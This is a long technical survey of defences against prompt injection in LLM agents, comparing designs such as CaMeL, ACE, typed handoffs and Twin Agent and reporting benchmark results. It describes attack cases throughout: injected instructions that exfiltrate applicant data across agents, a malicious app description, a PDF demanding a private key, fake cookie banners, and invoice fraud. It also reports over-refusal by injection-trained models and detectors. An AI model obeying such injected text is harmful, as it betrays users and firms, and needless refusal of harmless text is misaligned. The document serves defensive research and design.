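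Writing the whole program in advance also lets software check it before any tool runs. CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may finish a long investigation and then find that its last step is forbidden. CaMeLoT, an extension built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the order of the steps before the program runs. For example, it can check that a security team's agent asks for approval before cutting a computer off from the network. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of the problem and tries again. CaMeLoT caught all seven of the unsafe plans that its developers wrote to test it. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but most of the rules concerned order, and CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time.

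*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects to basing the plan on Python, arguing that several of the language's features, including the way errors can redirect a program, make the plan hard to analyze and prevent strong guarantees about where information goes. CaMeLoT partly answers this objection, since it reproduced 22 of 28 CaMeL policies by examining the restricted program alone. The other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who has access to a shared file.

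The worry about errors is justified. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two ways to leak information past it. In one, an attacker tries to trigger an error, and whether the error occurs reveals something private. The other uses an indirect dependency between values, which labels can miss if they track only direct use. CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent misleading text, such as a false summary of a poisoned document.

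### Several protected agents can still be unsafe together

The firm might give the last part of the clerk's request to a separate agent that handles all its messages. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a system like this, in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent. Each ran its own copy of CaMeL, with no policies switched on. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of information about job applicants, and the database contained an injected instruction to email that information to an outside address.

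The database agent and the coordinating agent kept to their plans because they treated the injected text only as data. The coordinating agent's program then put the summary into an ordinary sentence asking the notification agent to send it. The notification agent treated that whole sentence, including the injected instruction, as its user's request. Its planner therefore wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' information to the outsider.

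Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted as it crosses from one agent to another. They show that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask the agents to do, it affects any such system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted results. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, and the receiving planner can't read the values.

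They also built a benchmark of tasks for several agents. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own copy and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The improvement from 0.2% is tiny, but a benchmark average is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who knows where the gap is. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

### When the next step depends on the material

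A program written in advance can react to what the reading model finds if the planner has written a branch for it. "If this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar" needs only one branch. The email's sender then decides whether the action happens, which the user intended but an attacker could exploit. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* treats such tasks as the deepest open problem for this approach. CaMeL asks the user to approve the action, but the user may tire of approving requests, and an attacker can try to mislead them.

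Other tasks don't fit into branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the approach struggles when untrusted material specifies the sequence of actions, as when a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email. The paper says the same of Fides, a related system that calls its planner again after every step but hides the tool results from the planner.

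One study tested how far advance planning can go with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before every action. The study's planner instead wrote branches in advance for the screens it might meet, with questions for a reading model, such as whether a cookie banner was visible. These plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 tool calls for AgentDojo. About half the steps were fallbacks that never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

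That is more than one might expect from a planner that can't see the screen, but few users would accept the loss. The plan's branches also created a new vulnerability, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, a fake cookie banner in an advertisement could lead the agent to click through to a malicious site, because the plan already included a step for dismissing cookie banners. Policies like CaMeL's are hard to apply here because the same click can log a user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

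A compromise is to let the acting agent see the page with its untrusted regions hidden. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a system by Nikolić and colleagues that replaces these regions with labelled placeholders. The agent can query a quarantined model about a hidden region, but the answer has to be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. If the agent needs free text, the user has to approve it. The agent can react to the trusted regions of a page, but someone has to write rules that distinguish them from the untrusted ones.

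### ACE plans before it knows which apps exist

CaMeL's planner trusts the descriptions of the tools it can use. That is reasonable when the firm wrote the tools, but less so when users install apps from strangers. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the danger in *ACE* using IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each app in isolation. They gave it two apps for calculating taxi fares. One app's description included an instruction to leave out the other app, and the planner followed it.

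Their own system, ACE, keeps the planner from seeing the installed apps. The name stands for "Abstract-Concrete-Execute", and it works as follows.

1. The abstract planner sees only the user's request and, if necessary, a trusted note about the setting. It invents the apps it would like to have, such as a document loader and a summariser, and writes a program that uses them.
2. The concrete planner looks for installed apps that can do each invented app's job. It compares one invented app with one installed app at a time, so an app's description can't spoil a rival's chances.
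3. Ordinary software checks the resulting program for forbidden flows of information, such as bank details passing to an email app with clearance only for personal data.
4. An orchestrator runs each app in its own container, with only the permissions that the app needs.

A malicious app can still be chosen for a role by describing itself well and then return false data, but it can't change the program or get another app excluded.

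On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks through tool results, ACE never ran the attacker's app. It used the right app in about 60% to 85% of cases, depending on the models. Some of the failures came from planning without seeing the tools. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the concrete planner matched an invented app to the expected real one only about two thirds of the time. In 2,000 trials on a second benchmark, ACE ran an attacker's app three times, each time because the app suited the user's task.

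ACE got between 67% and 100% of answers right, depending on the task and the models, on a separate set of tasks that measured correctness, which neither benchmark did. Requests took roughly 11 to 48 seconds and cost between $0.01 and $0.55. Cost can rise quickly with the number of apps, because the planner may have to compare every invented app with many installed ones. ACE also handles only one request at a time and only standalone apps. The accounts firm chose its few tools itself, so it would be paying for a solution it doesn't need.

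### Letting the reader propose

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, reverse the arrangement. In their Trinity design, the agent that reads the untrusted material also proposes what to do about it. (They call this agent the planner, although in CaMeL and ACE the planner is the model that doesn't read.)

The reading agent chooses an action from a finite list and writes the proposal in a fixed format. A gate, which is ordinary software, allows or denies the proposal based on who the user is, which tools are permitted in the session and how the data is labelled. A separate worker with higher privileges carries out the allowed actions. The worker never reads the raw material, only labelled summaries or extracted fields.

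Bhattarai and Vu describe a PDF containing a hidden instruction to email a private key to an attacker. The reading agent may well propose sending the email, but the gate blocks it because the key is labelled "confidential" and nobody has authorised its release.

They also state a theorem that nothing a model writes can cause an action that is missing from the list or that the gate denies, provided the gate works correctly and every action goes through it. This is close to being true by definition, and the protection depends entirely on the rules. If the outsider's email takes over the accounts assistant's reading agent, that agent can propose any payment, and every proposal that the rules permit will go through. It might propose paying the same invoice twice, or leave out a supplier whom the outsider dislikes. Under a program written in advance, the outsider could falsify the details of a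 planned payment but couldn't introduce a new kind of action.

Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that a user with permission to send email can still send something harmful, and that a good gate is difficult to design. One of their rules denies the agent access to confidential data just after it has read something untrusted, unless the user confirms the access. That would prevent many thefts of data, but an agent that mostly reads untrusted material would often need confirmation.

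In return, the reading agent can respond to whatever it finds. It could deal with a whole inbox, whose contents no advance plan can fully anticipate. How well this works is unknown, because the paper sets targets but reports no measurements. The targets include no forbidden actions, wrongful refusals below 5% and a drop of less than 10% in completed tasks.

If somebody forgets a rule, a planner that doesn't read is safer because its plan still limits which actions are possible, whereas a reader that proposes actions lets the outsider do whatever the missing rule would have forbidden. A designer should therefore prefer a planner that doesn't read wherever the task allows it, as with paying invoices. A reader that proposes actions is easier to justify when the listed actions are easy to undo. It would be reasonable for an inbox assistant that can only file, flag and draft messages, but not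 for one that can also make payments.

### Choosing an arrangement

The security of every arrangement also depends on the ordinary software that runs it. The table leaves out context minimisation, which addresses untrusted requests. A designer can add it to the other arrangements.

| Does the next step depend on what the agent reads? | Arrangement | What it trusts | What untrusted material can still change |
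|---|---|---|---|
| No, and the model needn't see any results | Action selector | The user's request and the list of actions | Nothing about the choice of action |
| No, but the material supplies details for later steps | Plan-then-execute | The request, and the model that both plans and fills in the details | The contents of planned actions |
| No, and each document can have its own short answer | Map-reduce | The limits on each answer and the step that combines them | The answer about that document |
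| No, and the acting agent needn't understand the details | Dual model with opaque variables | The request and the acting agent | The hidden values |
| Only in ways the planner can anticipate | Code-then-execute, preferably with CaMeL's labels | The request, the planning model, the tool descriptions and any policies | Values that the policies allow, and the choice among existing branches |
| Only in ways the planner can anticipate, with apps from strangers | ACE | The request, the abstract planner and the clearances given to apps | Which app fills a role, and the data it returns |
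| Yes, in ways nobody can list beforehand | A reader that proposes, as in Trinity | The gate, its rules and the labels on the data | Which of the permitted actions the reader proposes, and their details |

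## Designing the handoff from reader to actor

In most of these arrangements the reading agent has to tell the acting agent something, and the designer decides what the handoff may contain. An empty handoff is the safest, and it is enough when the acting agent only moves values around, because it can do that with opaque variables. It is not enough if a user asks for a fix to a bug that a stranger has reported on GitHub. The acting agent changes the code, so it must not read the report, which could contain an injection. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues point out that without the report, the agent would have to guess at a plausible problem, perhaps in a repository with thousands of files.

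If the reading agent instead describes the bug in its own words, an attacker who has taken over that agent can choose those words.

### A form can still carry an injection

Putting the description into a form doesn't solve this if the form allows free text. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) built an email assistant from two agents. The reading agent could only save a summary, and the acting agent could send email but saw only that summary. The summary was a form with fields for the sender, subject, body summary and a list of action items, and a model can write a sentence into any of them.

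Cheng and Tsao started from 22,899 attacks collected in an earlier public challenge and kept the 649 that worked against a single agent running GPT-5 mini. When they ran those 649 against the divided assistant, injected content turned up in 63.7% of the summaries. (A simple pattern check did the counting. One of its patterns was any email address, so some of the flagged summaries may have been harmless.)

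When the reading agent filled in a form for a separate acting agent, none of the 649 attacks got the attacker's email sent. When the reading agent wrote an ordinary summary instead, two attacks succeeded (0.31%). When a single agent filled in the form and also held the email tool, 92 succeeded (14.18%). So most of the protection came from separating the agents, and the form added a little.

These are good results against old attacks. The attackers were trying to fool a single assistant that both reads and acts, so they had no reason to write text that would still work on a second model after being summarised. Cheng and Tsao didn't test attacks designed to do that, and they warn that the defence would weaken if an attacker found instructions that still work from inside a field.

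### Numbers and fixed choices only

Jacob and colleagues close the gap by banning free text. Their handoff may contain only these types of value:

- whole numbers
- decimals
- yes-or-no values
- choices from a fixed list

In type-directed privilege separation, the type of a value decides whether the acting agent may see it. An injected command needs at least some words chosen by the attacker, and a number contains none. A choice from a fixed list does contain words, but the designer wrote and vetted every option beforehand. That stops being true if the options come from untrusted material. For example, a list of product names copied from a web page is free text that strangers wrote.

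A handoff can combine many such values in lists and records. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists, because a long enough list of numbers could spell out a message for the acting agent to decode. A single number with no upper limit could do the same, so it makes sense to give every number a range. The software enforces these rules with a feature, offered by most model providers, that forces a model's output to fit a given structure.

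Letting the acting agent send anything to the reading agent is too permissive if the reading agent also produces opaque variables that end up outside the firm. The rationale for allowing it is that the reading agent can't do anything harmful with what it receives, but in Dongol's example, a drafted reply carried a user's private notes to a stranger.

### What the restriction costs

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three jobs in which the acting agent needs to know something about the untrusted material. For each job they built an undivided agent and a divided one with a typed handoff.

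| Job | Model | Tasks completed, undivided | Tasks completed, typed handoff | Attack success, undivided | Attack success, typed handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Scheduling meetings | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixing bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The shopping agent had to find and buy a product that matched each of 500 requests in WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products. The attacker was a reviewer who wanted to stop it from buying the right one. In the divided version, the reading agent gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. The acting agent saw the median of each score and the number of reviews. The median was a good choice because one dishonest reviewer can hardly move it.

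The test was easy, which may be why the table shows no loss in performance from this protection. WebShop has no reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some, and they graded the agent on whether the product matched the request. An agent that ignored the reviews would probably have done about as well. The study therefore shows that a pair of scores keeps injections out, but it provides much less evidence about how well those scores can replace a review.

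The scheduling test is more convincing. The researchers made up calendars for 100 pairs of people. In each pair, one person's agent emailed the other person to find an hour when both were free. During attacks, the other person tried to get the agent to reveal private details of calendar events, and the undivided agent revealed them in 63% of the email threads. In the divided version, the reading agent turned the thread into a list of time slots from a fixed set. The acting agent compared the list with the calendar and either proposed other times or booked the meeting. A description of the meeting went into the calendar as an opaque variable. Nothing important was lost, because the acting agent needs only the times to schedule a meeting.

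A bug report is much harder to reduce to numbers. The third study used 180 real reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark drawn from well-known Python packages. The handoff contained:

- the kind of bug, from a list of 52
- the expected size of the fix, from three options
- a list of suspicious regions in the code, each with a file number, a first and last line, and a role such as "suspected to contain the bug"

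The reading agent identifies each file by number instead of by name. Software numbers every file before the run starts and turns the number back into a name afterwards, so the agent can't write a file name of its own.

The researchers also found a way to use the reading agent's knowledge of the report without letting it write anything. A planning agent that had seen only the handoff wrote three plans in ordinary English for fixing the bug. A judge that had seen the report compared the plans and returned the number of the best one. The acting agent then started on a clean copy of the code with the handoff and the winning plan, so all the English it read came from agents that had never seen the report.

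Even so, the divided agent fixed 45.0% of the bugs and the undivided one 68.3%, so the typed handoff lost about a third of the fixes. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to how much of a real bug report's meaning is in its wording. The acting agent can learn from a line number where a function goes wrong, but not what its users expected it to do. They argue that 45.0% is still useful and compare it with the 48.0% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved on the same benchmark with no defence. The undivided agent also carried out the attacker's instruction 98.9% of the time. Few programmers would want security to set their tools back by a generation or two of models, but many would accept it for an agent that reads reports from anyone on the internet.

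The table also leaves out the work of choosing the fields. The researchers set aside 52 more bugs for development and tested considerably on them before settling on these fields. A designer with a different job has to repeat that work. A typed handoff only keeps out instructions, so a hijacked reading agent can still send false but well-formed values, such as the wrong line numbers.

### Letting the acting agent choose the question

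Some of that design work is unnecessary if the acting agent decides what to ask as it goes along. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which hides the regions of a web page that strangers can write to and lets the acting agent pick the type of each answer. For instance, the agent can ask for a decimal to find out how much the user sent a friend on Tuesday.

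The researchers tested three models on 100 tasks across ten websites built for the purpose, including a bank, a shop and a forum. Half the tasks required information from hidden regions. The models completed about as many tasks as they did with the whole page visible, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks cost less, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page. In a separate test, no injected attacks succeeded.

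These tasks were simpler than fixing bugs, and many had a short factual answer. On a set of tasks in GitLab, a working application for managing code, the agent failed a few tasks when it could receive only typed answers. It completed them when it could also request text for the user to approve. The guarantee also assumes that someone has correctly labelled the regions that strangers can write to. Labelling took 15 to 30 rules on each of three real sites.

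A fixed form limits the total information passed from reader to actor, but an agent that writes its own questions can keep asking. It could ask for a hidden message one letter at a time, with the alphabet as the allowed answers, until it had the text the designer meant to keep from it. Limiting the number of answers per page would prevent this.

### Short hints in free text

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, take the opposite approach to the problem of bug reports. They let free text through but keep it very short. Their design has an Explore Agent, which reads the untrusted material, and a Safe Agent, which acts. At each step:

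1. The Explore Agent looks at the untrusted material and at everything the Safe Agent has done so far.
2. It writes a hint about what the Safe Agent needs to know for its next action. The limit was 100 characters in most tests and 200 in one.
3. Software cuts or blocks a hint that is too long, and a detector blocks one that looks like an injection.
4. The Safe Agent, which has a standing reminder to treat hints as background information, chooses and carries out an action.

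The idea comes from compression, where a sender can save space by transmitting only what the receiver can't already work out. The Explore Agent can see which file the Safe Agent has open, so it can mention only the detail the Safe Agent has missed instead of summarising the whole bug report.

| Tasks | Model | Design | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 232 SWE-bench Lite bugs with injected instructions | GPT-5.2 | Undivided | 61.2% | 97.0% |
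| | | Divided, nothing passes | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undivided | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| 60 customer-records and finance tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | Undivided | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undivided | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

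An acting agent given no information about the bug reports fixed none of the bugs. When given hints, it fixed as many as an undivided agent. In a separate study with the same model, the agent using the typed handoff fixed a third fewer bugs than the undivided agent, but the two studies used different selections of bugs, so the comparison is rough.

In the comparison with CaMeL, Hu and colleagues let CaMeL's planner try 3 times instead of the usual 10 to save computing time. They say this lowered its score from the roughly 35% that CaMeL's developers reported. This explains only a small part of the gap.

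Twin Agent's average on AgentDojo also obscures a large drop on the Slack tasks, which involve workplace messages. Completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on those tasks but rose on the other three groups, most of all on travel, from 40.0% to 55.0%. Slack completion may have fallen because messaging tasks often involve passing on other people's text, and a 200-character hint has little room for it.

### How far to trust a hint

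Twin Agent's security depends on Hu and colleagues' finding that attacks on the strongest current models tend to need long injections. They assume that it is hard to find a short one that both gets past the detector and persuades the Safe Agent. But a short text can still contain an instruction, such as "Delete the tests folder", which is 23 characters long.

To test the assumption, the researchers ran an attack designed with knowledge of how Twin Agent works. As they expected, the Explore Agent passed on the attacker's text every time. The Safe Agent never obeyed it in single-step tests. Over whole tasks, however, malicious hints got past the detector at least once in 57 of the 232 cases, and in 11 of those the Safe Agent eventually did what the attacker wanted, for an attack success rate of 4.7% across all 232 cases.

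When the researchers reran those 11 tasks five times each, the attack failed all 55 times, which suggests the earlier successes were largely luck. This is not very reassuring, because an attacker can keep trying by filing more bug reports. The researchers also didn't test a stronger attack that adjusts its hints from step to step, because of the cost.

Designers can trade usefulness against security by changing the length limit on hints. In tests with limits between 50 and 200 characters, and with no limit, longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also made attacks succeed more often. The bug-fixing results come from only 20 bugs, so the exact shape of the trade-off is uncertain. At the shorter limits, running two agents costs about twice as much as running one.

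Hu and colleagues say that Twin Agent has no formal guarantee and that stronger attacks might defeat it. The design fails Willison's strict standard, under which anyone who gets text into an agent's context controls the agent, because the acting agent reads words that an attacker may have chosen. It still seems a reasonable choice for fixing bugs, where a programmer can review the change before anyone uses it. It seems less suited to payments, which take effect without a later review, and an invoice's details can be passed as form fields instead of free text.

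### Measuring how much a handoff can carry

A typed form and a short hint both limit how much information an attacker can pass through the handoff, and this limit can be calculated. If a handoff can take N different values, its capacity is log₂ N bits. One bit is enough to choose between two messages, and each further bit doubles the number of possible messages. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses this formula for a noiseless channel and treats a typed boundary as a way to cap the capacity from outside the model. The cap holds even if the attacker fully controls the model behind the boundary.

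*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Amazon for running agents, which includes a very narrow handoff. The agent that sorts bug reports never reads them. It calls a small program, which fetches the page containing a report and gives it to a new reader agent with no project files and no network access. The program asks the reader one question, such as whether the report describes a fault in a particular component, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear". It then passes that one word to the sorting agent and discards the reader.

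Three possible words carry at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. This limit holds only if the acting agent can detect no other variation in the exchange. If a strange reply produced an error message, for example, the error would be a fourth possible answer and the capacity would rise to 2 bits. L3M's program avoids this by turning every other reply, failure or timeout into "unclear". *AgentSys* (2026) describes a system that instead rejects any result that doesn't fit the form and lets that part of the task fail openly. An open failure is easier for an operator to investigate, which justifies the one extra possible answer. Timing is harder to deal with, because a hijacked reader could convey extra information by answering quickly or slowly.

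For the accounts assistant, the form from the first example can be shorter. It no longer needs the account number, which can come from the supplier's record. The invoice number, which suppliers write in whatever format they like, can travel as an opaque variable. The acting agent then sees three fields:

- the supplier, from a list of 40 approved ones, which carries log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits
- the amount, from £0.01 to £10,000.00, which has a million possible values and carries log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits
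- the payment date, within the next 90 days, which carries log₂ 90 ≈ 6.5 bits

The capacities of fields that vary independently add up, so the form carries about 31.7 bits. A 100-character hint can carry far more, about 657 bits, because an English keyboard has 95 printable characters, counting the space, and each carries log₂ 95 ≈ 6.57 bits.

| Handoff | Possible messages | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
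| "Yes", "no" or "unclear" | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 for a review | 121 | 6.9 bits |
| The invoice form | 3.6 billion | 31.7 bits |
| A hint of 100 characters | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 bits |

These figures are for one handoff. Twenty answers from the three-word reader carry as much information as one invoice form, and Twin Agent can send a new hint at every step of a long task. A designer who relies on low capacity therefore has to limit the number of handoffs too. Eisenach and colleagues have sketched, but not built, a meter that would keep running totals of the private information leaving an agent rather than the influence coming in.

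### What an attacker could do with 32 bits

Suppose the outsider who broke into the paper supplier's mailbox fully controls the reading agent and knows exactly how the form works. The form holds 32 bits, less than five characters of free text, which is too little for the outsider to argue with the acting agent. It is also too little for the outsider's bank details, since a British sort code and account number total 14 digits, or about 47 bits. Even if they fit, the form has no field that the payment tool would treat as an account.

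The outsider can still do a good deal of damage:

- The £4,200 invoice can become one for £10,000.
- The payment can go to any of the other 39 suppliers.
- The payment can go out today, before anyone has had time to query it, or three months late.
- Each further email produces another form, so five emails could ask for £50,000.

All this money would go to the real accounts of approved suppliers, so most thieves would gain nothing. But a dishonest supplier would benefit, and someone who only wanted to hurt the firm could empty its account.

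The number of bits is a poor measure of how much harm an attacker could do. The pence in the amount take up 6.6 of the 32 bits, but an attacker can gain at most 99p from them. Lowering the maximum payment from £10,000 to £5,000 removes only one bit but halves the possible loss. If the firm replaced the form with a yes-or-no answer to "Should we pay this invoice now?", the capacity would fall to 1 bit, but an attacker who controlled that bit could still release £10,000.

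This matters for rules that treat a small answer as a safe one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, in which each value's label records its type as well as its source. The types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no values through fixed choices to text. A policy can then let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email influence a consequential action, because the email's influence is limited to 1 bit, while refusing text from the same email. This is sensible when both answers have harmless results, such as filing a message in one of two folders. For a payment tool, the policy should also account for what each answer would trigger.

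Capacity is most useful for ruling out smuggled instructions. To limit the damage, the designer has to work out how much harm the worst message the form allows could do. Often the best remedy is to stop asking the reading agent for things the firm already knows. If the orchestrator can establish which supplier's mailbox an email came from, it can fill in the supplier itself. This removes only 5.3 bits, but it prevents an outsider from getting any of the other 39 suppliers named in the message.

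Staff can handle the amount the same way by keeping a list of open orders with agreed prices. The reading agent then only picks the order that an invoice belongs to, or reports that none match. With a dozen open orders, it has 13 possible answers (3.7 bits), and the worst possible result is paying an agreed price for an order that hasn't arrived yet.

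## Filtering and labelling material before an agent uses it

A typed handoff limits what the reading agent can pass on, but the reading agent still receives the outsider's whole email. Designers often put a filter in front of it, and sometimes another between the two agents. The word "filter" covers several different jobs:

- A detector decides whether text looks like an injection and blocks it if so.
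- A sanitiser rewrites text to take the instructions out.
- A data minimiser passes on only the parts that the task needs.
- A labeller leaves the text as it is but records where it came from, so that software can later decide what the text may influence.

Detectors and sanitisers work only if they recognise an attack. Minimisers and labels don't need to recognise one, but they restrict harmless material as much as malicious material.

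### Detecting suspicious text

Detectors are popular because a firm can add one without changing its agent. Most are small language models trained on examples of injections and harmless text. The detector scores each tool result, and the software blocks any that score above a threshold.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents receive. Liu ran the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, which produced attack-free results. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again and counted every changed result as injected. A third test used BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted.

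The table shows six of the detectors. The false alarms are for AgentDojo at each detector's standard threshold. For the detection rates, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless text.

| Detector | Harmless results flagged | Harmless tasks blocked | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
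| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

One false alarm is enough to stop a task, so a detector can block a far larger share of tasks than its false-alarm rate on single results suggests. The detector PIGuard gave the harmless message "Password updated." a score of 1.00, the highest possible. Tests on ordinary writing don't reveal this problem. In one such test, ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails.

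Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark usually raised many on the other, but a detector's detection rate on one benchmark poorly predicted its rate on others. PIGuard did well on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was new. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of tool results containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing attacks it hadn't. Liu concludes that a detector works on text similar in form to its training text, and advises firms to test detectors on their own agents' tool results.

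Detectors also do poorly against some kinds of attack. On BIPIA, every detector except PIGuard missed at least 61% of the injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task. A false account number with no instruction attached gives a detector almost nothing to find. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, tested injected instructions and planted false data on an undivided agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The instructions succeeded in 12.4% of AgentDojo tasks, and the false data in 38.1%.

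Filters are most likely to wrongly flag harmless text when it resembles an attack. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, describe a detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, a standard measure of detection on which 1 is perfect, but flagged about a third of harmless texts on security-related subjects. None of the detectors they trained could keep F1 at 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of these texts, at any threshold. Shire and Kim chose the texts to provoke false alarms, so rates in ordinary use should be lower. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 5.7% for a layered defence, with most of the false alarms on technical documentation that describes commands.

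A few suspicious words can make a filter flag harmless text. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a guard model called Granite flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts that contained one suspicious word and 10.6% of those that contained three. Training the agent's own model to resist injections can also make it refuse harmless text. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a model trained with a method called StruQ refused about 70% of 61 harmless samples, including documentation on how to "ignore whitespace differences" in a programming tool.

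Running several detectors together catches more attacks of some types, but *WAInjectBench* (2025) found that the combined false-alarm rate was nearly the sum of the separate rates, because the detectors tended to flag different harmless texts.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose the accounts mailbox receives 1,000 emails a month and one contains an injection. A detector that catches 82.2% of injections and flags 1% of harmless mail would flag about ten harmless emails and probably the bad one, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be false. Accuracy is a misleading measure for the same reason. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge to attack an email assistant, in which fewer than 1% of submissions fully succeeded. A program that labelled every submission a failure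 would be more than 99% accurate but would identify none of the successful attacks.

### Rewriting text to remove instructions

A sanitiser is meant to remove the harmful parts of a message and keep the rest. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes one that uses fixed rules and no model. It removes text that imitates a message from the user or the system, text that addresses the agent about its task, and any claim that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account details.

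The rule about payees would suit the accounts assistant, because staff confirm account changes by phone. But a clerk who saw only the cleaned email would never learn that a supplier really had changed banks. The rules can also remove too much, because they delete everything in a tool result after a sentence that addresses the agent, which could include the invoice total. Another rule looks for the template that a benchmark wraps around its injections. Real attackers have no reason to use that template, so scores on that benchmark probably overstate the protection.

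Fixed rules can't cover every phrasing, so other sanitisers use a language model. The model in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) receives the user's request and a tool result, and is prompted to remove any injected instructions unrelated to the request. *VIGIL* (2026) rewrites tool descriptions as neutral statements, without commands or false urgency.

The injection may also take over the rewriting model, which has to read it. Soft Instruction Control, a sanitiser described in *No More, No Less* (2026), tests for this by adding a harmless instruction about cleaning windows before the rewriting. If that instruction is still there afterwards, the software stops the run, on the assumption that the rewriter has failed. A second model then inspects the cleaned text and can also stop the run. The test is incomplete, since a rewriter that removes the sentence about windows may still leave the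 attacker's sentence.

Sanitisers work much better on some tasks than on others. *CommandSans* (2025) reports AgentDojo results for GPT-4o with PI Sanitizer. The agent completed 79.4% of tasks when it was not attacked and 54.0% under attack. Attacks succeeded 21.9% of the time overall, but 1.4% of the time on banking tasks and 67.6% on Slack tasks.

Sanitising can also corrupt ordinary data. Some attackers add characters that make their text look like a separate field of a tool result. A sanitiser can remove every character that might mark the boundary between fields, but web addresses and file paths contain many of the same characters. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that removing these characters made attacks succeed less often, but agents also completed far fewer tasks.

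An invoice is hard for any sanitiser to handle because it is itself a request for payment. The supplier's genuine request and the outsider's sentence are both requests for £4,200, and they differ mainly in the account number. A sanitiser can't use the email alone to determine which account is right.

### Passing on only what the task needs

A data minimiser can remove parts of an email without interpreting them. The firm's mailbox software could give the reading agent only the attached invoice and leave out the message, its signature and any older emails quoted below it. No model would then read the outsider's sentence unless it was in the attachment. The software would also discard a supplier's note in the message saying that this invoice replaces last week's, and the firm might then pay both.

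Zhang and colleagues describe a framework that gives each task its own agent. Their data minimiser follows a learned policy that could be wrong, so they add a firewall with fixed rules. The firewall converts outside content into a set format before the agent sees it, and checks what the agent sends out. Another filter checks the finished answer before it reaches the long-lived agent that holds the user's profile. When the minimiser withholds something, the agent may have to ask the user to justify its release.

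The cost depends on how much meaning was in the discarded text, as with typed handoffs, which suited scheduling much better than fixing bugs.

### What makes processed material trustworthy

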